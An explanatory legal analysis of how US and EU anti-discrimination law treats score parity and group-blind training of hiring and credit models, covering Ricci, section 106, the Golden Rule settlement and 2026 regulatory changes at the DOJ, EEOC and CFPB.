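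Matching score distributions across groups usually means using each person's group to calculate their score, so two applicants from different groups with identical records can get different scores. The adjustment reduces disparate impact, but using group membership this way can count as disparate treatment.

*Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case about firefighters' promotion exams, concerned this conflict. New Haven threw out the results because white candidates had done much better, and it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In 2009, the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. The majority cited the ban on rescoring tests by race, and reasoned that an employer who can't do that also can't go further and discard a test to get a better racial balance without that evidence.

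Justice Scalia wrote separately that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department took up that question in a 2026 opinion on the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). It concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of likely intent, which pressures them to discriminate by race.

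Former officials responsible for enforcing employment law disagree, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They say the Supreme Court has repeatedly enforced both parts of the statute without finding a constitutional conflict. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on Scalia's concurrence, which no other justice joined, and ignores how the majority in *Ricci* reconciled the two parts.

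The former officials have the stronger argument about existing precedent, because the majority in *Ricci* left disparate-impact law in place. But their argument gives little support to score parity by known group, because section 106 forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex even if disparate-impact law is fully constitutional.

*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends disparate-impact law on different grounds. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues that what matters most about any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires. On this view, the law mainly removes bad tests, and employers can keep a valid test even if average scores differ between groups.

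### How far group-blind training helps

A model that uses group membership only during training gives two people with identical records the same score, which avoids the most obvious form of disparate treatment.

*Ricci* offers some support for this approach. The majority said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training a model before anyone applies looks much more like designing a test than changing its results. Section 106 can also be read this way, since there are no results to alter until the model has scored someone.

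The opposing argument is that the developer chose the model for its racial effect. A penalty for differences between racial groups is written evidence of that purpose. The more accurate group-blind methods may also lower some applicants' scores largely because those applicants resemble members of one group. Guessing race from surnames would be especially hard to defend, since it makes an estimate of race an input again.

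The Supreme Court may soon clarify how much the purpose of a neutral rule matters. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The district selects students by lottery, and students at more affluent schools need higher test scores to enter the lottery (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). This resembles within-group norming, except that the groups are schools rather than races.

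Asian American students are concentrated in the more affluent schools. Their parents argue that the district designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino students and fewer Asian American students. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students' share of admissions was not lower than their share of applications. The Supreme Court will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy intentionally discriminates.

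If the parents win, roughly equal selection rates might not protect an institution that chose its selection rule to change the racial balance. The case concerns a public school district, so a ruling might not apply directly to private employers, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that it could affect how disparate-impact law works in employment.

Group-blind methods also have a practical weakness, as an older experiment shows. In 1976, five Black candidates failed an Illinois licensing exam for insurance agents, and the Golden Rule Insurance Company sued on their behalf. From 1985, the settlement required the exam's designers to prefer questions that Black and white candidates answered correctly at similar rates. Everyone then took the same exam under the same scoring rules. The procedure was based on the idea that a fair test gives every group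 the same distribution of scores.

The procedure narrowed the gap only modestly. It favored questions that had a gap of no more than about 15 percentage points and that at least about 40% of all candidates answered correctly. Gaps are usually smallest on very easy and very hard questions, but the second condition excluded the hard ones. The 1989 committee rejected the method for the GATB because it would have made the test less accurate and removed much less of the gap than adjusting scores. The same trade-off applies to modern training methods, although they can search far more possibilities.

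### US rules in 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, but Congress has not repealed it. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August 2026.

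In employment, the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion doesn't change the Civil Rights Act. Workers can still bring disparate-impact lawsuits under federal and state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But the opinion has made employers less sure whether to keep checking their hiring tools for unequal results, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). An employer that stops checking would avoid discovering unequal results, but a rejected applicant could still sue.

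The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. These guidelines tell employers how to show that a test with unequal results is related to the job. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review by October. The National Law Review reports that the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Without the guidelines, courts would still have to decide how large a gap is too large, but employers would have less official advice on that question.

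In July, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau eliminated the disparate-impact test for credit. NCLC's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, points out that the test had been in the main fair-lending regulation since 1977. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the rule, most of them opposed, but adopted it as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programs, which let lenders design loans for disadvantaged groups.

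Lenders still can't ignore disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and state laws remain unchanged, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* notes that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have especially strict rules. A national lender may therefore have to justify, in one state, a gap that no federal regulator would question. The lawsuit filed in October may test whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

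These changes weaken disparate-impact enforcement, which removes one reason for lenders and employers to adjust scores by group. The rules against disparate treatment remain, so lenders and employers have no more freedom to make such adjustments than before.

### European Union law

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. This test still applies to all employment, and for race and sex it also covers many goods and services.

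The EU has no general ban like section 106 on adjusting test scores, but its courts limit automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women in jobs where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference that allowed exceptions based on an individual assessment of each candidate. Automatically adjusting every woman's score would resemble the rule in *Kalanke*.

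Equal distributions can conflict with equal treatment, as they do in insurance. Since December 2012, following the EU Court of Justice's *Test-Achats* ruling, insurers in the EU may not charge individual men and women different premiums because of their sex. Averaging the premiums of men and women who hold the same rank within their own sex would seem to break this rule, because a man and a woman with identical records could pay different amounts.

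Group-blind training fits EU law better than norming scores within groups. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. This lets them compare score distributions and retrain a model, but it doesn't authorize treating people differently by group when the model later scores them.
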